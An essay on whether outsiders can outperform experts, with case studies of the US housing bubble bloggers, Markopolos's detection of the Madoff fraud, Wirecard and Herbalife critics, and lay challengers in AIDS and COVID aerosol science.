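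*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by the doctor Gregory Lewis, argues for deferring when many people who are as intelligent and better informed have looked at a question and reached a different answer, because one's own reasoning is no more reliable than theirs. Feeling certain is no reason to favor one's own view, since the other side feels certain too. A commenter on Overcoming Bias also argued that one's own opinion deserves no special weight. If there are signs of who is more accurate, one should defer to whoever shows them, and if there are none, the best available answer is the average of everybody's views.

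The forecasting evidence somewhat supports this argument. The educated public in the 2022 tournament and the undergraduates in Tetlock's study both did much worse than the experts, and the average of many people's forecasts regularly beat most of the individuals. On most questions, a person with no track record should probably go with the specialists. The herding model describes an exception, since an average of thirty forecasts is worth much less if twenty-nine of them are copies of the other one.

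Leech and Yagudin point out that even if the best expert in a field predicts better than the average amateur forecaster, an outsider may struggle to identify that expert. Good amateur forecasters are easier to identify because they have public scores. So the realistic choice may be between an average expert and an excellent generalist. The generalist could easily predict better on questions that resolve within a year or so, but nobody has a score yet on questions like extinction by 2100.

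## Who foresaw the American housing crash?

American house prices peaked in July 2006. By early 2012 the national index had fallen 27.4% and the index for 20 large cities had fallen 35.1%, according to S&P Global (2016). Prices did not return to their 2006 peak until September 2016.

The boom had been just as unusual. As Gerardi, Foote and Willen point out in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), inflation-adjusted house prices had hardly changed between the late 1940s and the mid-1990s. Between early 1997 and early 2005 they rose 72% on the Case-Shiller index and 41% on the government's index, so even people who agreed there was a boom could disagree about its size.

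### How McBride arrived at 14%

Bill McBride had studied chemistry, earned an MBA and retired from a career in technology before he began to worry about house prices. He told the Los Angeles Times about a woman at his gym who had bought a home for ten times her annual income. On 11 January 2005 he tested his suspicion on his blog, Calculated Risk, using publicly available figures.

House prices had risen 49% since January 1998. Household incomes had risen 17% before inflation, and the rate on a 30-year mortgage had fallen from 6.99% to 5.88%. McBride reckoned that the lower rate let a buyer borrow 19% more for the same monthly payment, and he cut this to 15% to allow for higher taxes on a dearer home. Higher incomes and cheaper loans together justified this much of the rise:

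$$1.17 \times 1.15 \approx 1.345$$

The gap between this 34.5% and the actual 49% was his overvaluation of about 14%, which he blamed on speculation or easy loan terms.

The calculation contains two slips. The 14 is a gap in percentage points, which is 11% of the justified price (1.49 ÷ 1.345 ≈ 1.11). The 19% is the ratio of the two interest rates, which would be correct for a borrower who only ever pays interest. On an ordinary 30-year mortgage, the payment that supports $100,000 at 6.99% supports about $112,000 at 5.88%, or 12% more. Using 12%, with no allowance for taxes, puts the overvaluation at about 13%, so the two slips nearly cancel.

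The choice of starting year mattered more. In June 2005 a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, *What is a bubble and is this one now?*, made a similar calculation starting from 2000, when mortgage rates were above 8%. Prices had risen about 50% since then, but the monthly payment on a $300,000 house was now about $1,750, slightly less than the $1,800 a month that living there was worth. By those figures, a house was a better bargain than it had been in 2000. The post warned that the harder question was how to account for buyers' hopes of future gains.

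McBride's figures were already out of date. He noted that prices had risen another 8.9% in the first nine months of 2004 while incomes stayed flat. Including that rise, with mortgage rates unchanged, raises the overvaluation from 11% to about 21%.

### Why he looked at the buyers

A gap between prices and incomes can always mean that the model is wrong. McBride made a second argument in *Housing*, an April 2005 post on Calculated Risk, about who was buying and how they were paying. The National Association of Realtors had reported that investors bought 23% of all homes and that another 13% were second homes.

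He treated a speculator as someone who stores houses. Buying a house to resell later reduces the supply on the market and raises today's price. The speculator profits as long as prices rise faster than the cost of holding the house. If prices merely stop rising, speculators have to hold on at a loss or sell, and the houses they sell add to the supply and push prices down.

Risky loans also brought forward demand from later years. Nearly half of California's home buyers took interest-only loans in 2004, up from almost none in 2001. Many of them could keep their homes only if their incomes or house prices rose before the payments did. McBride repeated the story of a Californian builder whose lender had approved 90 potential buyers for loans with fully variable rates. When the builder asked for a rate fixed for three years, which cost slightly more, only about 15 still qualified.

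This was better evidence than the 14%, because low interest rates could explain a high price, but it was much harder to explain away buyers who would be in trouble if prices stopped rising.

Doris Dungey supplied the detail on lending. She had worked as a mortgage banker for 20 years, and Calculated Risk (2008), in *In Memoriam*, says that she and McBride began discussing changes in lending practices in early 2005. She became his co-writer in December 2006, while on medical leave for the cancer that killed her two years later. National prices had already peaked by then, so her posts mainly explained a crash that was under way. They explained it well enough that Federal Reserve analysts cited one in a paper on subprime lending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doris J. Dungey dies at 47*. (Subprime loans are loans to people with poor credit records.)

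### Piggington and the Housing Bubble Blog

Rich Toscano started Professor Piggington's Econo-Almanac for the Landed Poor in 2004, after moving back to San Diego and deciding to rent. He had no background in real estate. In a February column for Voice of San Diego (2006), he said he was certain that the ratio of local prices to incomes would fall "by an awful lot". He refused to say when, or how much of the adjustment would come from falling prices, since the Federal Reserve might push up wages instead. His best guess was a downturn of at least five years, with falling prices accounting for a substantial part of the adjustment.

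Ben Jones started the Housing Bubble Blog in late 2004 and ran it from northern Arizona. He had a background in business, economics and accounting, according to the property appraisers Miller Samuel. He collected stories from local newspapers and let his readers argue about them. The blog's archive for January 2005 already includes links about the boom in subprime loans and trouble at Fannie Mae, the largest buyer of American mortgages (The Housing Bubble, 2005).

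The Los Angeles Times' *Real Estate Blog of the Week* (2007) praised the site but noted that most of its posts and comments were bearish. Readers who read only that site would have seen plenty of evidence for a crash and very little against it. The bloggers also had a modest financial interest in their audience. MediaShift (2006) reported that Toscano, Jones and Patrick Killelea of Patrick.net made decent money from ads, donations or subscriptions, though none had quit his day job.

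McBride was more willing to publish evidence against his own view. In February 2005, after several gloomy posts, he listed some good news in *Housing* (Calculated Risk, 2005). California had just had its strongest January for home sales since records began in 1988, and few borrowers there were defaulting.

### What the economists argued

Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, argued in 2002 that only a bubble could explain house prices. They had risen almost 30% after inflation since 1995, while rents had risen about 10%. Baker also pointed out that the share of rental homes that were empty was the highest on record, which made a jump in rents unlikely. He rejected low interest rates as an explanation because real rates (interest minus expected inflation) were not much lower than in the mid-1990s.

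In 2003, Robert Shiller of Yale and Karl Case studied house prices and surveyed buyers. They found that prices followed incomes fairly well except in eight coastal states. More worryingly, recent buyers in San Francisco expected prices to rise 15.7% a year for ten years, which would more than quadruple them. The economist John Quigley objected that buyers might not understand compound growth. Case and Shiller concluded only that some cities showed elements of a speculative bubble, but by June 2005 Shiller was comparing the market with the stock mania of 1999.

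Gerardi and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, reviewed what economists had written during the boom, especially between 2004 and 2006. Pessimists like Baker and Shiller were a small minority. Others were confident optimists, but most economists who studied the question declined to take a position.

The optimists had a serious argument. Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai said in 2005 that buyers should compare rent with the full yearly cost of owning a home, called the user cost. As a share of the home's price, it is

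$$u = r + t - s + m - g + \rho$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, $t$ property tax, $s$ the tax saving on mortgage interest and property tax, $m$ maintenance, $g$ the expected rise in the home's value and $\rho$ compensation for risk. A fair price is the yearly rent divided by $u$. If $u$ is 5%, a house is worth 20 years' rent, and if it falls to 4%, the house is worth 25 years' rent. Prices can therefore rise by a quarter while rents stay the same. When $u$ starts higher, the effect is smaller, so a fall from 8% to 7% justifies a rise of only 14%.

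The weakness is $g$, because if buyers expect prices to soar, $u$ falls and almost any price looks fair. The three economists avoided this by setting $g$ to each city's average price growth over 25 years, and still found little sign of a bubble at the end of 2004. But this assumes that a house bought at the top of a boom will gain as much value as one bought in an average year.

Margaret and Gary Smith were the most adamant of the sceptics. In 2006 they compared houses with similar rented ones in ten areas, and found only San Mateo County, near San Francisco, significantly overpriced. They thought San Bernardino County, inland from Los Angeles, was significantly underpriced. That August McBride predicted that housing jobs would "fall dramatically" in the same region, known as the Inland Empire. The region became one of the worst-hit places in the country.

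The pessimists made mistakes too. In August 2005 Paul Krugman argued in The New York Times that housing bubbles could form only where building was difficult, mainly on the coasts. But Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land and built many houses, had some of the most extreme booms and busts.

The undecided economists sometimes came close to a good forecast. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin found that yearly rents had fallen from at least 5% of house prices before 1995 to a record low of 3.5% in 2006. They calculated that if the ratio returned to 5% by mid-2012, prices might fall about 3% a year, or 15% in all. Prices fell nearly twice that much, but the economists had the right direction and almost the right end date.

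Gerardi and colleagues concluded that the optimists of 2005 were wrong but not unreasonable, because economic theory could not show what houses ought to cost. The three worked for an institution that had also missed the crash, so they had some reason to be lenient, but their evidence that serious people disagreed is convincing. They also suggested that some economists kept quiet to protect their reputations, as the herding model predicts, or to avoid frightening the markets. Academic journals were also slow to publish. Many papers that appeared in 2006 had no data from 2005 or later, while bloggers could use a figure on the morning it came out.

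### Did the people selling mortgages know?

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested the common belief that Wall Street saw the crash coming and sold bad mortgages anyway. They looked at how mortgage-finance managers handled their own homes. They took 400 people from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, mostly vice presidents and managing directors who traded or issued mortgage-backed bonds. Using public records of every home each person had bought or sold, they compared this group with 400 analysts who covered shares outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers outside property law.

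Managers who knew about the bubble should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. The table shows what happened in 2005 per 100 homeowners.

| 2005, per 100 homeowners | Mortgage-finance managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a dearer home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

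After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in purchases between managers and share analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between managers and lawyers could have been. The managers' pay had jumped during the boom, which might explain some of the buying. But their property portfolios performed worse overall than those of either other group, and they sold many of the homes they had bought in 2004–2006 during the bust.

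The study is limited because the managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Some may also have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise "somewhat flimsy", since people who expect prices to fall still buy houses. That is a fair reason not to read much into one purchase, but it doesn't explain why the managers bought more than the analysts did. The evidence weighs against a general conspiracy of silence and makes Dungey look unusual for her trade.

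### The price of being early

Baker acted on his forecast by selling his two-bedroom flat in Washington in May 2004 and renting a similar one nearby. Local prices rose another 38% or so before they peaked in May 2006, according to The New York Times' *They Cried Wolf. They Were Right* (2007). If they then fell as far as the 20-city average did, the flat would have ended up worth about 10% less than when he sold it, but the sale would have looked like a mistake for years before that.

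David Lereah, who had defended the boom as chief economist of the Realtors' association, complained that people who had been predicting a bust since 2001 should admit their error too. He had a point, since someone who put off buying in 2002 because of Baker's article missed four years of rising prices, and may have given up waiting and bought just before the peak.

Michael Burry, a doctor who had become a hedge fund manager, began buying credit default swaps on subprime mortgage bonds in 2005. A swap works like insurance, in that the buyer pays a premium every year and collects if the bond fails. At a 2% premium, insuring $1 billion of bonds costs $20 million a year. Many subprime loans had a low rate for the first two years, so Burry expected loans made in 2005 to start failing in 2007, when the payments jumped. He had to persuade his investors to wait until then.

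Burry's fund lost money in 2006 while the stock market rose, and his investors demanded their money back. He refused to let them withdraw the part tied up in the swaps, and some threatened to sue, as Michael Lewis recounts in *The Big Short*. The bet made a very large profit in 2007, but if his investors had been able to leave a year earlier, he would have had to sell the swaps before they paid off.

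John Paulson, another fund manager, made a fortune from the same kind of bet, based on a simpler argument. His colleague Paolo Pellegrini found that real house prices had risen 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and over 7% a year since. He concluded that they had to fall almost 40% to return to trend, though those growth rates imply a fall nearer 24%. Gerardi and colleagues wrote that this reasoning would have earned a zero in an undergraduate finance exam, because standard theory gives no reason for an asset's price to return to its old trend. Yet real house prices had fallen about 35% by 2012.

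### McBride after the crash

McBride's forecasts after the crash show that he was not a permanent pessimist, because he changed his mind several times.

In February 2009, with the economy still shrinking, he wrote a post called "Looking for the Sun" that shocked readers used to his pessimism. In 2011 he declined to forecast a recession, and none came. In April 2008 he had used the length of an earlier bust in Los Angeles, 86 months, to estimate that real prices would reach bottom around early 2013, according to *2012* (Calculated Risk, 2025). When rents and inventories improved sooner than expected, he moved the date forward and called the bottom in February 2012, the month the national index stopped falling. Angry readers emailed to say that he was too optimistic.

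Some fellow bloggers were backing the same view with their own money. The Tim, who ran the site Seattle Bubble, noted that same month in *Bubble Bloggers Buying Houses* (2012) that he and the bubble bloggers of San Diego and New Jersey had all bought homes within nine months. They had started their sites in 2004 and 2005 to warn people against buying. Jones seems to have been slower to change his mind, since in 2015 The Tim published a comment by him among the replies of the "perma-bears".

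In January 2018 McBride denied that there was a new bubble, citing slow building and careful lenders. That December he publicly disagreed with Shiller, who had called the boom gigantic. He gave a similar answer in 2021, adding that prices could still fall but would not cascade downwards. He was applying his 2005 test, in which high prices without speculation are not a bubble. Later evidence supports him. *Comparing Two House Price Booms* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that rents and demand explained much more of the 2020s boom than of the one before 2006.

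McBride chose the successes listed in *The Long and Winding Road* (Calculated Risk, 2025), so the list probably flatters him. But he had a habit of grading his own predictions. At the end of 2006, he wrote in *Year End Predictions* (Calculated Risk, 2006) that he had missed that year's surge in oil prices "big time".

### How much the blogs got right

The blogs were right that there was a bubble, but so were many other people. The Wall Street Journal found 1,608 stories mentioning a housing or property bubble in the top 50 American newspapers in 2005, up from 268 in 2003. In an online poll that May, 81% of the Journal's readers said there was a bubble, Econlib reported. By the middle of 2005 the idea was common, and the economists who doubted it disagreed with newspaper readers as well as bloggers.

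McBride's account of the mechanism was much more distinctive. In June 2006 Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies forecast that sales and construction would dip only modestly unless the wider economy stumbled, according to Salon's *The man behind the Housing Bubble Blog* (2006). Two months later McBride argued that such forecasters had cause and effect backwards, and that the housing bust would damage the economy. He was right, but his outlook for 2007 missed a large part of how this would happen. It covered construction jobs, foreclosures and homeowners who could no longer borrow against their houses, but not the collapse of banks.

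The blogs' timing was poor. In February 2005, McBride wrote on Calculated Risk that the cycle might have peaked the previous October, but he wanted several more months of data before worrying. In April he expected stable prices for the rest of the year, but they kept rising until the summer of 2006. Toscano gave no date, so he avoided this error.

Few bloggers expected a crash as large as the one that came. Toscano told Inman News in February 2007 that housing markets deflate over time and "will never burst". Debi Averett, who ran a Phoenix blog called Housing Doom, did not expect a sudden drop either. McBride thought the same, because sellers refuse to cut their prices and so sales fall first. At the end of 2006 he collected several forecasts in Calculated Risk (2006), in *Housing in 2007*, along with his own:

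| Forecaster | Forecast for house prices |
|---|---|
| PIMCO, a bond investment firm | Roughly unchanged in 2007 |
| McBride | Down 1% to 3% in 2007 |
| UBS, a bank | Down 10% in 2007 |
| Christopher Thornberg, economist | About the same in 2011 as in 2006 |
| Gary Shilling, economist | Down at least 20% over the whole bust |

McBride was forecasting a single year of a bust that he expected to last several, so his figure is not directly comparable with Shilling's. He did forecast the whole bust for the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2006, working from earlier busts and allowing for a larger bubble, he predicted that prices there would fall 40% or more after inflation over five to seven years. San Francisco prices fell 50% after inflation in a little over three years, according to *Look Back* (Calculated Risk, 2016). The best national forecast on McBride's list was still that of Shilling, a professional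 economist.

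## How did outsiders catch frauds that auditors and regulators missed?

A single check can expose false accounts because they already exist, whereas the housing bloggers had to wait years for events to prove them right. Harry Markopolos convinced himself in about four hours that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was a fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received his evidence in May 2000 and still had not acted on it when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

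### Markopolos's arithmetic

Markopolos traded options at a Boston firm that was losing customers to Madoff, and his boss asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2010). Although he worked in finance, he was an outsider in this case because he had no authority over Madoff and no access to Madoff's books. He and three unpaid helpers worked from marketing documents, interviews and newspaper prices.

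Madoff called his strategy a "split-strike conversion". He said he bought 30 to 35 stocks that tracked the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He said he also bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which cost the seller money if it rises above a higher one. Done honestly, this strategy produces smaller losses and gains than the market.

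Madoff's marketing document stated that the options covered the same dollar amount as the shares. One contract covers 100 times the index, which closed at 776.75 on 2 May 2000, so the number needed on each side was

$$\text{contracts} = \frac{\text{money in the strategy}}{100 \times 776.75}$$

That day the whole market held 102,745 call contracts and 122,731 puts. In his files for the SEC (2001), Markopolos estimated that Madoff was running $3 billion to $7 billion this way. In his covering email of March 2001, he added that journalists believed the figure was over $12 billion.

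| Money in the strategy | Contracts needed on each side | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

Only the sum in the last row is impossible by itself. For the smaller sums, Markopolos's argument also relied on the claim that nobody could hold a third of all the contracts without other traders noticing and exploiting it. He later told Congress that Madoff had clearly been "several times the size" of the options market. That was true by the end, but not in 2000 according to his own figures. In December 2008, *Madoff Strategy Dwarfed S&P 100 Options in Trades ‘Never Done’* (Kearns, 2008) reported that all the S&P 100 options outstanding could protect only $3.25 billion of shares. Madoff's business supposedly managed $35 billion, about eleven times as much.

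The finance professor Jayanth Varma notes that Markopolos also considered whether Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, which the public count would miss. Markopolos argued that private trades on that scale would have broken the banks' limits on dealing with one customer, and he asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks.

Madoff's returns were also suspiciously steady. He reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market fell in 26. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) simulated the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008 and compared it with Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. The simplest simulation earned 11.68% a year, slightly more than Fairfield Sentry's 10.59%, but its returns were over four times as variable, with a standard deviation of 10.72% against 2.45%. More realistic option prices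 cut the simulated return by about five percentage points. The strategy could not have produced returns as steady as Madoff's, even if an investor might have attributed their size to skill.

Markopolos was less sure what kind of fraud he had found. In his files for the SEC, he allowed that Madoff might simply be brilliant or lucky, and admitted that he had no hard evidence. He thought Madoff might be front-running (trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders) or running a Ponzi scheme (paying old investors with new investors' money). According to *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (Markopolos, 2009), he met 14 French and Swiss banks and funds in 2002, and all of them boasted that Madoff would still take their money even though he had closed his fund to new investors. Extra money would have diluted a front-runner's profits and made him easier to catch, whereas a Ponzi scheme always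 needs more. Markopolos therefore moved towards the Ponzi explanation, which was correct.

### Why the SEC did not act

The SEC's inspector general reported in August 2009 on the agency's failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. According to the summary in Klock's *Lessons Learned from Bernard Madoff*, SEC staff had carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff and his firm, and none was "thorough and competent". The inspector general found no improper relationship between Madoff and the staff, so corruption does not explain the failure.

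The SEC missed its earliest chance to catch Madoff in 1992. Two Florida accountants had raised $440 million by promising investors guaranteed returns of 13.5% to 20%, and they told the SEC that Madoff invested the money. The SEC shut the accountants down and fined them, but did not properly examine Madoff, who was supposedly earning those returns.

By November 2005, when Markopolos sent the SEC's New York office a longer report, each inadequate inquiry had become a reason to discount the next warning. Peter Lamore, an SEC examiner, admitted to a colleague that earlier emails about a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him, but he felt better after reading the report. He wrote that it made basically the same allegations as before, and that its author wanted to make money and was on "a fishing expedition" (Lamore 2005). According to testimony published by the SEC, the inspector general's staff later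 questioned a witness about an email in which another official recalled similar allegations from the 1990s.

Markopolos had asked about a reward. But in an email to the SEC, he said that its reward programme covered only insider-trading cases, which would include front-running, and he still called a Ponzi scheme the likely explanation. If he had been shaping his analysis to get a reward, he should have favoured front-running.

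The inspector general also found that enforcement staff had asked another regulator whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. They learned that he held none and did not follow up. In a 2008 email to the SEC, Markopolos described a fund manager who asked Madoff for his trade tickets, found that none matched the public record of options trades, and withdrew his money. Markopolos had the story second-hand, but it fits what Linda Thomsen, the SEC's head of enforcement, told a House hearing when she complained that people in the industry were reluctant to report their peers (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). Professionals who saw through Madoff could protect their own clients by staying away, and had little to gain by speaking up.

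Auditing did not protect investors either. Madoff's auditor was a one-person accounting firm, and members of Congress found it hard to believe that nobody had pursued this. Markopolos's warnings did not stop the fraud, which ended only because investors, frightened by the financial crisis, asked for more cash than Madoff had. Markopolos has become a standard example of the ignored expert, including in Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017).

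### Wirecard

The regulator acted against critics of Wirecard, a German payments company. Some of these critics were short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In 2016 a group of short sellers published an anonymous report accusing Wirecard of money laundering. In January 2019 Financial Times reporters used a whistleblower's documents to describe suspected forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office.

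In February 2019, BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, on suspicion of market manipulation. The reporters kept investigating, and in October they published documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented much of its business with outside partners.

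Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade, but refused in June 2020 because €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Philippine banks could not be found. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September. If BaFin suspected manipulation, it could reasonably have investigated both Wirecard and its critics, but by banning short selling of Wirecard's shares, it signaled to investors that the critics were at fault.

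### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Madoff and Wirecard are famous because the critics were right. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) more systematically studied alleged frauds at American companies with over $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed small firms and weak cases, and kept 216 alleged frauds. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed it.

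The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the frauds. The table breaks down the other 152 by who revealed them. The analysts' share comes from Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010).

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock market analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
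| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Dyck and colleagues found that short sellers and journalists together uncovered 27.5% of the frauds they studied, compared with 17.5% for auditors and the SEC. The short sellers' share is partly an inference, since they often hide their role. Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud came out. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

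Employees, the largest group, are insiders, and they often suffer for speaking up. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. Money made a difference. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Auditors had an incentive to stay quiet, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

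The companies usually settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have been gross negligence or mistakes. The sample also leaves out undetected frauds and honest companies that faced accusations. It therefore shows who found the known frauds, but measuring how often short sellers' accusations are true would require a list of every accusation, including the ones that failed.

### Why fraud suits outsiders

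Fraudsters can falsify some records, but they cannot control all the others that those records must match. Madoff could print fake trade tickets, but the trades he claimed required more contracts than existed on the Chicago options exchange. Wirecard forged bank letters for money that was not in the bank. An outsider can therefore expose a fraud without understanding the whole business, by finding one figure that disproves the company's claims.

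The critic can also profit by selling the shares short, winning customers from a dishonest competitor, collecting a reward or making a name as a journalist. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to ask whether someone who spots an error would gain by fixing it. The profit motive worked badly with Madoff, because his fund had no public shares to sell short and Markopolos would have had to get any reward through the regulator he was trying to persuade.

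### Ackman's bet against Herbalife

In December 2012 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman presented more than 300 slides arguing that Herbalife, which sells diet shakes through a network of distributors, was a pyramid scheme. He claimed that distributors made money mainly by recruiting others and that few customers outside the network wanted the products. He had bet about $1 billion against the shares and expected them to fall to zero once regulators acted.

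The Federal Trade Commission also accused Herbalife of misleading recruits about their likely earnings and of rewarding recruitment over sales. In July 2016 the company agreed to pay $200 million and to base at least two-thirds of its American distributors' rewards on verified retail sales. The commission did not formally charge Herbalife with being a pyramid scheme, though its chairwoman declined to say that it wasn't one.

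Ackman forecast that Herbalife would collapse, but it stayed in business. Another investor, Carl Icahn, bought a large stake, and the shares eventually traded at more than double their price before Ackman's campaign. Ackman closed his bet against the company by early 2018, having lost hundreds of millions of dollars. He was right, however, that Herbalife treated many distributors unfairly.

Ackman had researched the company for a long time, but he had no equivalent of Markopolos's options count. His case depended on how much of the product reached real customers, which outsiders could only estimate, and on whether officials would apply a legal label. Although he appeared to be exposing wrongdoing, his bet was largely a forecast of what a regulator would do.

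### Can a critic with a bet be trusted?

A short seller who accuses a company profits when other people believe the accusation, whether or not it is true. Herbalife's shares fell by more than a third within a week of Ackman's presentation, so he could have made a large profit before anyone had tested his claims. He kept the bet for about five years, which suggests that he believed the claims, though his belief did not make them true.

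A critic's motive is a reason to check the work carefully, not to skip the check as Lamore did. Anyone could have repeated Markopolos's calculation with a newspaper, whatever they thought of him. The critic's bet matters more when an accusation depends on anonymous witnesses or private documents, because readers have to take more on trust. The accused company usually has more money at stake than the critic, and it controls the records.

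### Where the comparison with forecasting breaks down

A danger that has not happened yet leaves no false records to find. The housing bloggers' nearest equivalent to the options count was McBride's overvaluation estimate, but it depended on what he assumed houses ought to cost, whereas the number of option contracts did not depend on anyone's theory. Parts of a forecast can still be checked without relying on a theory, such as McBride's figures on speculative buyers and risky loans, but the step from those facts to a crash cannot.

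The rewards are different too. Burry's bet against the housing market paid out within about two years. Someone who warns of a catastrophe decades away can't easily make such a bet, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect. Without such bets, financial gains and losses can't attract careful critics or drive out careless ones.

Even Markopolos's team was much worse at predicting what would happen next than at detecting the fraud. Frank Casey, who tracked Madoff's finances for the group, concluded in June 2005 that the scheme was unravelling because Madoff was trying to borrow from a European bank. He saw the same signs in May 2007. Casey was right that Madoff was a fraud and needed cash, but the scheme lasted until December 2008, three and a half years after Casey first thought it was unravelling.

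## When have outsiders been right against scientists?

One false record can expose a fraud, but settling a scientific dispute usually takes new experiments and people trained to interpret them. Only some outsiders taught themselves to do this. The best way to avoid selecting cases by their outcome is to compare critics who were right with critics who were wrong in the same fields and years.

### AIDS activists and AIDS denial

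John James, a former computer programmer with no medical training, published a San Francisco newsletter called AIDS Treatment News. In May 1986 he told readers that AZT was an effective, inexpensive and probably safe treatment for AIDS. In a six-week safety trial, the drug had stopped the virus replicating in 15 of 19 patients. James expected doctors to wait about two years for it.

*Impure Science* (1996), a history of AIDS research by the sociologist Steven Epstein, tells the story. James worked out the death toll of the delay from the fact that AIDS deaths were doubling every year. When deaths double every year, about three-quarters of the total occur in the last two years (24 of 31 in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16). A two-year delay would therefore account for about three-quarters of all the deaths up to that point.

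James urged other activists to learn how drug trials worked, which he thought non-scientists could do fairly easily. He thought the researchers were too specialised and too dependent on their funders to give the public an objective view, though he didn't think they were corrupt.

In the next trial, 145 patients received AZT and 137 received a placebo. By September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The trial ended early because doctors may ethically give patients a placebo only while they are unsure which treatment is better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in March 1987.

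James was right that AZT worked in the short run. But it cost $8,000 to $10,000 a year, and 21% of the patients who took it in the trial needed blood transfusions. Itzhak Brook, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee and cast its only vote against approval, warned that nobody knew the long-term effects. The European Concorde trial later supported his concern, finding that infected people without symptoms who took AZT immediately lived no longer than those who waited. American AIDS deaths kept rising until combinations of drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, so James's estimate of the lives at stake was far too hopeful.

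The activists had more lasting success in changing the trials. They won seats on the committees that planned government trials and helped get promising drugs to patients who could not join a trial. According to *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a Times Higher Education review of Epstein's book, Martin Delaney and others like him changed the culture of drug testing at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. Epstein admits to strong sympathies with the activists, but he says that no party had all the answers and that all of them changed position. In 1994, for example, the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial had tested it.

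Sociologists call what these activists acquired interactional expertise, meaning enough command of a field's language and reasoning to discuss it with its specialists.

Peter Duesberg had much better credentials than James. He was a virologist at Berkeley, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV did not cause AIDS, and he later attributed the disease to recreational drugs and AZT. Duesberg was a scientific insider, but a community of lay followers formed around him.

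People with haemophilia provided a good test, because contaminated clotting products had infected some of them and not others. In *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population of haemophiliacs* (1995), Sarah Darby and colleagues followed British men with severe haemophilia. Before the epidemic, about 8 in every 1,000 died each year. The rate stayed at 8 among those without HIV, but reached 81 among those with it in 1991–92. Duesberg was still defending his theory in print nearly twenty years later, which fits the definition of a crank.

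Duesberg's ideas also influenced Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, who put him on an advisory panel in 2000. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) estimates that the government's delays in providing treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Duesberg was partly right about AZT's toxicity, since doctors first prescribed a higher dose than necessary, but this does not show that he was right about the cause of AIDS.

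### Aerosols and ivermectin

On 11 February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that the new coronavirus was airborne. He then apologised for using a "military word" and said he had meant droplets, as *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts. On 28 March the WHO tweeted that Covid was "NOT airborne".

The difference mattered because large droplets soon fall to the ground, so washing hands and keeping a short distance apart should give good protection. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float for hours and build up in a closed room, so ventilation and well-fitting masks become much more important.

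In July 2020, 239 scientists in 32 countries published an open letter asking the WHO to change its advice on how COVID-19 spreads. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who led the letter, were credentialed experts on airborne particles but had no say over infection control. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* notes that most of the WHO's advisers on the subject were hospital clinicians, expert in matters such as wound care, where handwashing works well. The aerosol scientists could cite laboratory findings that speech and singing produce few droplets but many aerosols. They could also point out that almost everyone who had tried to grow the virus from surface samples had failed.

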